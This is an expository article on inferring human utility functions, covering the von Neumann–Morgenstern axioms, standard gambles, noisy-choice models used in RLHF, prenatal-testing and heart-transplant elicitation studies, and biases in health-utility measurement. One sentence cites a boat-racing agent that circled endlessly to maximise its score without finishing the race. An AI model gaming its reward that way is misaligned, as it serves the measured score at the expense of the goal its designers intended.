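# Learning utility functions from human data: why good data is scarce and how elicitation biases it

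## What a utility function is and what counts as evidence about one

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, so that a person prefers the option with the highest expected number. Daniel Bernoulli used a version of the idea in 1738 to explain why a rich man and a pauper should value the same lottery ticket differently, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted it because a system that acts for someone needs some representation of what that person wants. Researchers can't observe the numbers directly, so they have to infer them from people's answers, ratings, comparisons and behaviour. Each inference depends on an assumption about how people answer and choose.

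### Why instructions do not settle the matter

*Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013), which dates from 1998, uses a simplified version of a program that advises pregnant women on prenatal tests. It covers one condition, Down's syndrome, and two tests that can detect it, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis. Testing can cause a miscarriage. The program recommends a plan with branches, such as taking one test, stopping if the result is negative, and otherwise taking the other test. Even this simplified model has 22 outcomes, and their probabilities depend on the mother's age.

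Suppose a woman tells the program to find out early whether the child has the condition, and not to risk a miscarriage. Both instructions are clear, but they conflict. To resolve the conflict, she would have to say how much risk she would accept for how much knowledge, for each test and each branch of the plan. Following instructions literally can also go wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and an artificial agent that had learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled endlessly, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

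With a utility function the woman's trade-offs need stating only once. Write U(o) for the utility of outcome o, and P(o | h, s) for its probability when a woman with medical history h follows strategy s. The program computes

EU(s | h) = Σ P(o | h, s) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o,

and recommends the strategy with the highest total. The probabilities come from medical studies and hold for anyone with the same history. The utilities are hers, and they matter: Chajewska and colleagues found that a patient's attitudes to miscarriage and to having a child with a serious disease had considerable influence on which plan came out best.

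### Why a ranking is too little

She needs more than a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Here are two walkers who rank the three outcomes identically.

| | Walker 1 | Walker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
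| Dry, carrying an umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |

Walker 1 should take the umbrella and walker 2 should leave it, because the middle outcome is halfway from the worst outcome to the best for walker 1 but only a third of the way for walker 2. Leaving the umbrella is a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome, so taking it is better only when the middle outcome is more than 40% of the way from worst to best.

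An ordinal utility function gives only the order of preference among outcomes, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. A cardinal utility function also gives the relative sizes of the gaps in preference between them, which a program needs when it has to choose under risk.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained why anyone's preferences should fit a formula of this sort with a theorem about lotteries, which are options that yield each outcome with a known probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the theorem's four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the person finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, they also find C at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B lies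 between A and C in the person's preferences, some probability mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence, the least obvious axiom, requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a given chance of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, provided that the remaining probability goes to the same thing in both cases.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

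EU(L) = p₁ · u(O₁) + p₂ · u(O₂) + …,

where p₁ is the chance that lottery L yields outcome O₁, and so on. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. If u fits the preferences, then so does a · u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Someone who rates holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff at 0, 0.75 and 1 could equally rate them at 1, 4 and 5, because Bangkok stays three quarters of the way up.

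An outcome has no absolute amount of utility, and we can't compare two people's numbers without a further assumption. Two travellers may both assign utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 to three outcomes, though one traveller's scale runs from torment to a dream come true and the other's from bad to slightly less bad. Averaging utilities across people therefore requires a decision about how to put them on one scale.

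Each axiom has its critics. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are as different as two more people becoming literate and two more people living to sixty. Many people say they would accept no risk of death, however small, to gain $10, which would violate continuity, yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The best-known defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money.

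People violate the independence axiom in a well-documented way, which the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s. Suppose someone will draw one of 100 tickets. In the first choice, you can have $2,400 for certain, or a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. In the second, you can have a lottery that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets or one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 lottery in the second. If we set u($0) = 0, which we can do because the zero point is arbitrary, the first choice implies 0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. Decision theorists still disagree over whether people should choose differently or the axiom should be dropped, but any utility function fitted to these people will get at least one of their choices wrong.

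### Measuring a utility with a gamble

The theorem also supplies a method of measurement, the standard gamble. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Offer the person a choice between some middle outcome B for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability π and the worst otherwise. Vary π until the person is indifferent. If that happens at an 80% chance of the best outcome, then

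u(B) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

In the prenatal program, the top of the scale is a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy in which the woman knows throughout that the child is unaffected, and the bottom is her own death. A utility of 0.8 for another outcome means that she would give up that outcome for a gamble with an 80% chance of the best result and a 20% risk of dying. Chajewska and colleagues write that analysts commonly put death at the bottom because they presume it is equally bad for everyone. This is a convention for aligning different people's scales, and nothing in the theorem supports it. The method also assumes that people treat a stated 80% as 80%, which they often do not.

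### Choices with noise in them

Much of the data available to AI developers records only which of several things a person picked. People also slip, hesitate and contradict themselves, and under the strict theory a single contradiction would rule out every utility function. The usual remedy is the noisy-choice model, the assumption that people choose the better option more often the larger its advantage in utility. For two options it reads

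P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

If the two options are equally good, the person picks each half the time. If A is better by 1, the probability of picking A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and if A is better by 3, it is about 95%. We can also use the formula to infer utilities from choices. If someone picks A in 73 choices out of 100, we can infer that A is better by about 1.

A gap of 1 means something different on this scale than it did in the standard gamble. There, 1 was the difference between death and the best possible pregnancy, and nobody picks death over a healthy baby 27% of the time, as the two-option formula would predict for a gap of 1. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) therefore multiplies u(A) − u(B) by a coefficient β, which represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when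 β is large the person almost never picks the worse option. With β = 10 on the 0-to-1 scale, the person picks the best outcome over one worth 0.8 about 88% of the time, and over the worst outcome practically always. Choices of this kind determine only the product of β and the gap, so an analyst must assume one to learn the other.

In a standard gamble, cardinal information about strength of preference comes from the risk a person will accept, whereas in the noisy-choice model it comes from how often the person is inconsistent. Someone who always picks A therefore shows that A is better but reveals almost nothing about how much better.

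The formula is called Boltzmann, logit or, for pairs, Bradley–Terry. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), researchers adopted it first for learning from demonstrations and then for learning from comparisons. It is still used, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which applies it to both. Jeon and colleagues derive one justification for it, which is that it is the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person whose choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average.

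### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning, utility takes the form of a reward function, which gives a number for each step or response. The system learns by trial and error to maximise the sum of these numbers over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, often a chatbot's language model, to maximise a score learned from people's judgements of its outputs. The learned function that produces this score is called the reward model.

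Jeon and colleagues show that the noisy-choice model applies to many kinds of behavior if we treat each act as a choice among the things the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the act counts as a comparison between stopping at that moment and finishing the planned movement. A push that corrects the robot's arm is a choice among all the pushes the person might have given. Shoes lined up by a door are also evidence, because somebody made the effort to arrange them.

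How much a choice reveals depends on what else the person could have chosen. In one of their examples, a robot crosses a room with a rug, and the unknown reward depends on keeping off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. A person compares two paths that both end at the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug. That rules out every reward function that favors walking on the rug, but it leaves the value of the goal open. A demonstration rules out more, because the person could have walked anywhere and still went to the goal.

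A demonstration doesn't come with a list of the alternatives the person had, so the analyst has to supply one. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong list can lead to a wrong reward. For example, if a bystander doesn't press a robot's off switch because they don't know it exists, the standard reading is that they chose to let the robot carry on.

### Three things the data might be about

"What the person wants" can mean several things, and they may conflict. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book flights. She says in a questionnaire that comfort matters most to her, but her past bookings are all for the cheapest ticket, usually with two stops. After adding up the lost sleep and the airport meals, she might decide that the direct flight would have been worth the money.

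Her questionnaire answer is a stated preference, which is what a person says they prefer when asked. The bookings show a revealed preference, which is what a person's choices imply they prefer, assuming the choices express preference. Her verdict on reflection comes closest to her considered values, which are what she would endorse if she were informed and had thought it over. People who speak of someone's "true values" usually mean considered values, but the notion is disputed. For example, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that people partly construct their preferences during interaction.

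Gabriel makes finer distinctions among the things an AI system might follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. In practice, these distinctions are less clear. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely addressing the difference between values and preferences explicitly.

Each kind of data is mainly evidence about one of the three kinds of preference. Surveys, ratings and standard gambles are evidence about stated preferences. So are the comparisons that raters make for RLHF, because a rater is answering a question and usually doesn't have to live with the option picked, although the noisy-choice model treats these comparisons as choices. Clicks, purchases and demonstrations are evidence about revealed preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also places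 IRL under revealed preferences, and describes methods that try to remove cognitive biases from the data as attempts to recover informed preferences.

No ordinary data set records people's considered values directly. The closest evidence is what people say after they have had the relevant facts and some time to think, or behaviour that an analyst has corrected for known mistakes. Making those corrections requires a theory of what the mistakes are. The gap between ordinary data and considered values matters because, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, the preferences behind a person's clicks may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning adjusted to what the person thinks is available.

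Which of the three meanings of preference we use also affects whether the completeness axiom holds. If a preference is whatever a person chooses, it always holds, since the traveller has to book something. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better, she may have no judgement about some pairs, so completeness can fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists understand preference as this kind of judgement.

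### Shortcuts on both sides of the question

Measuring utilities for 22 outcomes with a full set of standard gambles takes a long and tedious interview, so in practice people use quicker substitutes, such as a rating, a comparison, or a few questions plus an assumed formula. Using such a substitute is called heuristic elicitation, and it gives the right answer only if its simplifying assumption holds.

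Some substitutes lose little information. Instead of asking for the exact chance at which a woman is indifferent, the program can ask whether she prefers an outcome to a gamble with an 80% chance of the best result. If she does, her utility for that outcome is above 0.8, which may be all the decision requires. Chajewska and colleagues used questions like this to match a new patient to a group of earlier patients whose utilities were already recorded. The method works if she resembles one of the groups.

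They measured errors by utility loss, which is how much expected utility a person loses by following the plan chosen from the assumed utilities instead of the plan that is best under her true ones. Both plans are scored with her true utilities. Advising walker 2 with walker 1's utilities would give a loss of 4.4 − 4 = 0.4. The loss is zero when the wrong utilities lead to the same plan.

Other shortcuts produce errors in a consistent direction. One common shortcut is to score each feature of an outcome separately and add up the scores. A study of patients found that this fails in the prenatal case because the features interact. A woman who has miscarried will generally want to be able to conceive again, while a woman with a healthy baby may or may not. Suppose the program's questions cover only the situation after a miscarriage, and a woman's answers imply that a possible future pregnancy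 adds 0.3 to the score. The program then adds 0.3 to every outcome that leaves pregnancy possible. If she wants no more children after a healthy birth, the program will overrate the plans that protect her fertility, even if she answered truthfully.

Bias can also come from the respondent's mental shortcuts, which psychologists call "heuristics", such as reacting to the most vivid word in a question or picking the longer of two texts without reading either to the end. Collecting more answers of the same kind will average out random slips but will not reduce either sort of bias. Going back to the full set of gambles would remove the error from adding up scores, but a respondent who recoils from the word "death" would still do so in every gamble that mentions it.

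## Why direct measurements of utility are scarce

The 22 outcomes in the prenatal program were already a simplification. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013, originally 2000) describes the same decision with five attributes.

| Attribute | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Test | none, chorionic villus sampling, amniocentesis | 3 |
| Condition of the fetus | unaffected, Down's syndrome | 2 |
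| Loss of the pregnancy | none, miscarriage, termination | 3 |
| Knowledge of the fetus's condition | none, accurate, inaccurate | 3 |
| Successful future pregnancy | yes, no | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 108 outcomes, and one more yes-or-no attribute would double that to 216. Simplifying the problem and dropping the very unlikely combinations still leaves 66. Miriam Kuppermann, whose team interviewed women at a San Francisco clinic about these outcomes, estimated that an interview could cover about ten an hour. At that rate, one woman would need almost 11 hours for all 108 outcomes, or between six and seven hours for the shorter list.

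Measuring utility with standard gambles is slow because the interviewer has to repeat each gamble at different odds until the answer changes. A typical gamble offers a pill that either cures a condition or causes a painless death. Researchers still use this method. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* (2025), a study of breast reconstruction, the interviewer demonstrated the exercise using blindness as an example, then took each participant through it for seven outcomes. Because the participants faced a possibly fatal illness, they then repeated the process with a variant of the gamble.

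Simple comparisons are quicker, but the 108 outcomes form 5,778 pairs (108 × 107 / 2), which would take 16 hours to compare at ten seconds each. A woman who never contradicted herself would need to make only about 600 comparisons, because a sorting procedure could infer the rest from transitivity. Her answers would still give only a ranking, which is not enough for a decision under risk.

### Nobody can answer for someone else

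The program can reuse its probabilities for every woman with the same history, but not its utilities. No doctor is an expert on how bad a miscarriage would be for a particular woman, so someone has to ask her.

Clinicians have often avoided the problem by using one "universal" utility function for every patient. According to Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, this led them to recommend prenatal testing for all women over 35. Such advice suits only some of these women. In 1998 Chajewska and colleagues worked out which of 18 possible plans was best for each woman in the San Francisco database. Whatever age they assumed for the women, each of four different plans was best for some of them.

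Researchers may also have no data on a whole group of patients. *Evaluating patient values and preferences for thromboprophylaxis decision making during pregnancy* (2012) sets out a plan to study how pregnant women weigh treatment to prevent blood clots. A systematic review of patients' preferences about such treatment had found no studies of pregnant women.

### Hard questions and tired respondents

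Patients find these questions difficult. Chajewska, Koller and Parr report that people need training before they can answer, and that a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers. The answers become less reliable as the odds on offer approach the point of indifference, which is the point the interviewer is trying to find.

Fatigue makes this worse. Practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that people become much more likely to answer inconsistently after the first few questions. This claim comes from professional experience, not measurement, but it suggests that the tenth hour of an interview would produce poor data even from a willing patient.

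In the San Francisco study, 51 of 70 women completed an interview that covered 22 outcomes using two methods, the standard gamble and a visual analogue scale. On the scale, the respondent marks a point between the worst outcome and the best. The scale is easier to understand and much faster, but the two methods produce very different utilities, so researchers can't simply substitute one for the other. The 19 women who didn't finish may also have differed from the rest. If some stopped because they found the subject painful, the completed interviews underrepresent people who feel that way.

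### Adding up the parts

The obvious way to shorten the interview is to stop measuring every outcome separately. A factored utility function is a sum of smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few attributes:

u(x) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uᵣ(cᵣ).

Here x is a full outcome, c₁ is the part of x in the first cluster of attributes, and so on. If no attribute appears in more than one cluster, the function is additive.

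In the simplest case, each of the five prenatal attributes has a cluster to itself. An interviewer could then measure one reference outcome and, for each attribute, the effect of switching to each of its other values. That takes less than an hour, because it requires 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 measurements instead of 108.

The shortcut assumes that changing one attribute has the same effect on utility whatever the others are. Suppose a woman's true utilities are as follows, with the other three attributes fixed.

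| | Unaffected fetus | Fetus with Down's syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Termination | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the interviewer measures only the first three numbers, the fourth comes from the additive formula. Termination lowers her utility by 0.8 when the fetus is unaffected, so the formula subtracts 0.8 from 0.5 and gives −0.3, which is worse than her own death. Her actual utility for that outcome is 0.6. The program would advise her to continue an affected pregnancy, although she would choose to end it.

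Measuring the fourth number wouldn't solve the problem, because no additive function can represent this woman's preferences. An additive function has the same gap between birth and termination in both columns, so the same choice is better in both. A test result could then never change what she should do, so testing would be worth its risks only if she valued the knowledge for its own sake.

Additive functions often fail on real data too. Earlier studies used linear regression to look for additive structure in databases of measured utilities, and Chajewska and Koller report that it rarely seems to exist. The structure is also hard to find by asking people. A woman can't give the utility of "a miscarriage" until she knows the rest of the outcome, such as whether she can conceive again.

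### Letting attributes interact

A generalised additive function allows the clusters to overlap. We could put pregnancy loss in one cluster with the condition of the fetus and in another with future pregnancy. That would fit the woman in the table, and also a patient who cares about being able to conceive again only if she loses this pregnancy. This function takes 13 numbers. Even if every pair of attributes interacted, 34 numbers would be enough, and eliciting them would take between three and four hours of interviewing.

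It is hard to find out which attributes interact, because these functions have no intuitive meaning that an interviewer could easily check with a patient. Chajewska and Koller therefore wrote a program that searches for the structure in a database of answers, and ran it on the 51 completed interviews. The best models divided the women into three groups, and models scored higher when they allowed different interactions in different groups. As one would expect, pregnancy loss interacted with both Down's syndrome and future pregnancy. Chajewska and Koller warn, however, that the database is too small to treat these models as the true structure.

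Their simulations give a rough idea of how much data is needed. They simulated people whose utilities had a known structure, in a problem with only 12 outcomes. When everyone shared the same structure, with some attributes interacting, the program needed between 100 and 750 people to recover it. With two groups it needed 1,000 to 5,000, and could still be wrong about one attribute. With two groups and 100 people or fewer, it always reported one group with no interactions and one in which everything interacted, regardless of the true structure. Researchers might therefore have to interview hundreds or thousands of people before they could shorten the interview for a new patient.

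### Borrowing from earlier patients

Matching a new patient to earlier ones requires no assumption about the structure of her utility function. Chajewska and colleagues took 55 complete utility functions from the San Francisco study, grouped women for whom the same plan would be nearly optimal, and built a tree of yes-or-no questions to assign a new patient to a group. The tree required at most six questions for a teenager and at most five for a woman of 45. Some questions asked her to compare an outcome with a fixed gamble. The program chose odds in gaps between the recorded utilities, so that few women would find the two options almost equally good.

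To test the method, they left some women out of the database and measured each one's utility loss under the plan for her assigned group. The results were promising for teenagers and women of 25 and 35, but the losses were higher at 45. A plausible explanation is that Down's syndrome and miscarriage are both more likely at that age, so a small difference in utilities can change which plan is best. If so, the method was less accurate when the best plan depended more on a woman's own values.

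The newcomer also has to resemble someone in the database, because people considering the same choice can have different preferences. *The impact of psychological distance on preferences for prenatal screening and diagnosis* (2025) compared pregnant women with women who weren't pregnant. Both groups wanted accurate tests with a low risk of miscarriage, but the pregnant women were less sensitive to cost and would pay more for improvements. People who have lived through an outcome also tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it.

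Matching gets harder when the earlier records are incomplete. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2013, dating from 2001) uses 44 students' answers to 42 questions about length of life. A typical question described a 50% chance of living m more years and a 50% chance of living n, and the student named the number of guaranteed years that would be just as good. If someone considers an even chance of 0 or 20 years as good as 8 guaranteed years, their utility function u satisfies u(0) + u(20) = 2 · u(8).

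Even 42 such equations leave much of a utility function undetermined. Ha and colleagues therefore define the distance between two people as the probability that they would rank two randomly chosen prospects differently, averaged over all the utility functions that fit their answers. Two students with identical answers still have a nonzero distance between them, because they may disagree about anything the questions didn't cover.

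### Asking only what could change the decision

Most decisions don't require the whole utility function. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that if an outcome can't happen in a particular case, its utility is irrelevant, and that some relevant utilities affect the decision too little to be worth asking about.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr based a procedure on this idea. A program starts with the distribution of utilities in a population and finds the plan that is best on average for someone drawn from it. It then estimates how much utility the person can expect to lose if the questions stop there. If the expected loss is below a set limit, the program recommends the plan. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, the expected improvement in the decision from learning the answer. It then updates the distribution and repeats these steps.

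In the umbrella example, suppose being dry with free hands is worth 1, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with an umbrella is worth m. With a 60% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.4. If the program knows only that m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.5, the average value of m, so taking it is better.

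Now suppose the program asks whether m is above 0.4. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, in which case m averages 0.7 and the walker takes the umbrella. If the answer is no, the walker leaves it and gets 0.4. The expected utility with the question is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58,

so the question is worth 0.08. Asking whether m is above 0.9 is worth nothing, because taking the umbrella is better on average after either answer. Chajewska, Koller and Parr prove that, if the utilities of different outcomes are statistically independent, the most valuable question is always at a point where two plans tie, as they do here at 0.4.

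The walker's one answer settles the decision, but it shows only that m is above 0.4. If the chance of rain falls to 20%, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.8, and the walker has to answer another question because m could be above or below that. Efficient elicitation therefore does little to relieve the shortage, since the data it produces are hard to reuse for other decisions.

The procedure also needs a starting population distribution, which has to come from a database of earlier measurements. If a woman is unlike the people in that database, the program may stop too soon because it calculates her expected loss from the wrong distribution.

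Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), identify three more assumptions behind adaptive questioning: preferences stay stable during the interview, the model has the right form, and the answers are not too noisy. They simulated people who violated each assumption and compared adaptive questions with random ones. When people changed their preferences drastically partway through and the cases had many features, adaptive questions did no better than random ones and sometimes worse, because the program had chosen them using answers that no longer applied. A badly wrong model also removed the advantage. Adaptive questioning remained useful when the noise and instability were small and the model was roughly right.

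### Forty comparisons for a heart-transplant policy

An adaptive interview can now be quite short if researchers make a strong assumption about the form of the utility function. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 people from academic communities how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Each question showed two sets of results for the whole system, and the respondent picked one or said they were too close to call. The results covered six objectives: years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel.

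They assumed that utility is linear,

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆,

where each x is the score on one objective and each w is its weight. This is an additive function with the further restriction that every extra unit of an objective is worth the same as the last. They justify the restriction with a proof that, for utility functions that merely rise with each objective, finding the best outcome for just two people can take an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

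Under the linear assumption, each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights. Suppose there are two objectives, and their weights add to 1. Someone who prefers one unit of the first to one unit of the second must give the first a weight above 0.5. If they would also give up one unit of the first for three units of the second, that weight must be below 0.75.

Respondents needed 39.8 comparisons on average, with a range of 17 to 74. These figures exclude people who gave up, typically after about eight comparisons. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for travel distance, but weights varied a good deal between individuals.

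Zilberstein and colleagues then used the average weights to train an allocation policy, and tested it in a simulation based on real patient records from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect hindsight, while current US practice achieved 66%. But a much simpler policy, which gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years of life to gain, achieved 92% without using the respondents' weights. So on this measure, most of the improvement over current practice didn't depend on knowing the exact trade-offs.

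These percentages use the elicited utility function as the standard, so they can't show whether the function is right. To check that, the researchers asked each respondent to make ten more comparisons. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% after leaving out comparisons that respondents had called too close. Guessing would get about half. Many of the mistakes were near-ties, and forgiving those where the model put the two options within 0.1 of each other raises the 80% to 93.6%.

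They also tested whether language models, which aren't restricted to a linear formula, could use the respondents' answers and written explanations to predict better than the linear function. Among the 13 people who gave explanations, the linear function predicted 82.3% of the answers and the best language-model method predicted 79.2%. The difference is four answers out of 130, so it is weak evidence that the true preferences are linear.

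The ten further questions had the same format as the earlier ones and came right after them. Success on them shows that people answer this kind of question fairly consistently, but not that they would give the same answers a month later or endorse the resulting policy. The 26 participants also came from academic communities, and they can't represent patients and transplant doctors.

The comparisons also contain no information about attitudes to risk, because every option was a guaranteed outcome. Someone whose true utility was the square of the linear score would give the same answers, since squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, but they would judge gambles differently. A standard gamble would reveal this difference. For example, a guaranteed score of 0.5 and an even chance of 0.3 or 0.7 are equally good on the linear scale, while the gamble is better on the squared scale,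 with an expected utility of 0.29 against 0.25.

### Why plentiful choices do not fill the gap

Websites record millions of clicks, and AI companies collect large numbers of comparisons between chatbot answers, but these choices are not measurements of utility. For example, a million choices between videos contain no information about how much risk of miscarriage a woman would accept to learn early whether her child has Down's syndrome.

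Even choices on the right subject give limited information about utilities. If a woman chooses amniocentesis over no test, and we assume that she chose well, we learn only that one weighted sum of 22 unknown utilities is at least as large as another. We could use the noisy-choice model to estimate the difference if we saw her make the same choice many times, but she will face it only a few times in her life.

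Combining many people's choices creates another problem. Suppose a million people each choose once between A and B, and 73% pick A. Everyone might value A more by 1 on the noisy-choice scale and sometimes pick B anyway, or 73% might strongly prefer A while the rest strongly prefer B. In the first case A is better for everyone, but in the second it is worse for 270,000 people. Collecting single choices from another million people wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Asking each person the same question several times could, but that means going back to measuring people one at a time.

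## How the form of the question changes the measured utility

Even when researchers question people one at a time, different methods give different utilities for the same outcome. Health economists have worked on this problem longest. They calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying the years a person lives by the utility of their state of health, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. *Behavioral Theories That Have Influenced the Way Health State Preferences Are Elicited* (Henstock, Wong and colleagues, 2022) lists the UK, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among the countries that use QALYs to assess treatments.

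An error in a utility can therefore affect which treatments patients get. Suppose a treatment would restore someone to full health for ten years. The gain is 5 QALYs if the utility of their illness is 0.5, and 6 if it is 0.4. Overestimating the utility of an illness makes curing it look less valuable and keeping people alive with it look more valuable.

### Three ways to ask about back pain

Suppose a researcher wants to know the utility of living with chronic back pain for ten years.

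On a rating scale, the respondent gives a health state a number, often from 0 to 100, or marks a point on a line, as in the visual analogue scale. If death is at 0 and full health at 100, the utility is the rating divided by 100. This assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in value, so that going from 20 to 30 is as big an improvement as going from 80 to 90. Nothing in the task makes people answer that way, because they don't have to give anything up.

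In a time trade-off, the respondent says how many years in full health would be just as good as ten years with back pain. If T₂ years in full health are as good as T₁ years in the state, then

u = T₂ / T₁,

so an answer of eight years gives a utility of 0.8. The formula assumes that every year counts the same, however far off it is. Someone who would give up two years out of ten should then give up four out of twenty. Attema and Brouwer (2010), in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, describe the evidence on this as mixed.

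In the standard gamble, the respondent chooses between ten years with back pain and a treatment that gives ten years of full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The utility of living with back pain is the p at which the respondent is indifferent, provided that they maximise expected utility and take probabilities at face value.

If all these assumptions held, the methods would agree. But Bleichrodt's *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities* (2002) cites a series of studies in which the standard gamble gave systematically higher utilities than the time trade-off. Rating scales have a reputation for giving the lowest utilities.

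### Where the differences come from

Prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose under risk, explains much of the disagreement between utilities measured with different forms of question. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) sets out its current form. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they are loss averse, meaning a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. They also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. For example, raising the chance of a prize from 90% to 100% matters more to them than raising it from 60% to 70%.

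Bleichrodt worked out how these tendencies affect each method. In the time trade-off, the respondent starts with ten years of back pain, and the alternative offers better health but fewer years. A loss-averse person is reluctant to give up years, so the measured utility is too high. We can calculate by how much. Let λ be the number of times more a loss counts than an equal gain. Someone who accepts eight years in full health gains 1 − u in each of those years and loses u in each of the other two, so

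8 × (1 − u) = λ × 2 × u.

If λ is 1, this gives the usual answer of 0.8. If λ is 2.25, the utility is only 0.64.

The error changes direction if the researcher asks how many years with back pain would be as good as eight in full health. The respondent now has to give up health to gain years. If losses of health also count 2.25 times as much as gains, a person whose true utility is 0.64 will ask for about 18 years, and the formula gives 8/18, or 0.44, compared with 0.8 on the original question.

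Discounting, which means giving less weight to later years, affects only the time trade-off. People give up the last years, which matter less to someone who discounts than the formula assumes. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, the first eight years contain 84% of the value of all ten. The true utility is then 0.84, which the time trade-off underestimates. The standard gamble is unaffected because back pain and full health both last ten years.

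Probability weighting affects only the standard gamble. In one of Bleichrodt's examples, a person treats a 70% chance of full health as if it were 55%, so an answer of 0.70 corresponds to a utility of 0.55. People tend to underweight probabilities above about 35%, and most answers to standard gambles are well above that, so the method usually overestimates utility.

People also give extra weight to the quantity they are asked to state, an effect psychologists call scale compatibility. In the time trade-off they answer in years, which makes years seem more important and raises the measured utility. In the standard gamble the effect can raise or lower the utility, depending on which probability they focus on.

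Rating scales avoid these problems because they involve no risk and no trade, but Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2008) explain in *Health Utility Bias* that a rating depends on which other states the respondent is rating. If the set runs from 0.30 to 0.70, a person who spreads it over the whole scale will rate a state worth 0.40 at 25 out of 100. They also cite an experiment in which people rated the size of the number 9 higher than other people rated the size of 221, presumably because each group compared its number with others that had the same number of digits.

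| Source of error | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | No known effect | Too high | Too high |
| Discounting | No known effect | Too low | None |
| Probability weighting | No known effect | None | Usually too high |
| Scale compatibility | No known effect | Too high | Either way |

Doctor and colleagues reasoned that errors in ratings should largely cancel out over many studies, since each study uses a different set of health states, while errors in the time trade-off and the standard gamble should remain. They pooled 27 studies, with 2,206 people who had used both a rating scale and the time trade-off and 1,318 who had used a rating scale and the standard gamble. On average, ratings were about equal to time trade-off utilities but lower than standard gamble utilities by 0.23 standard deviations of the individual differences. Correcting the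 standard gamble utilities for loss aversion, framing and probability weighting removed the difference.

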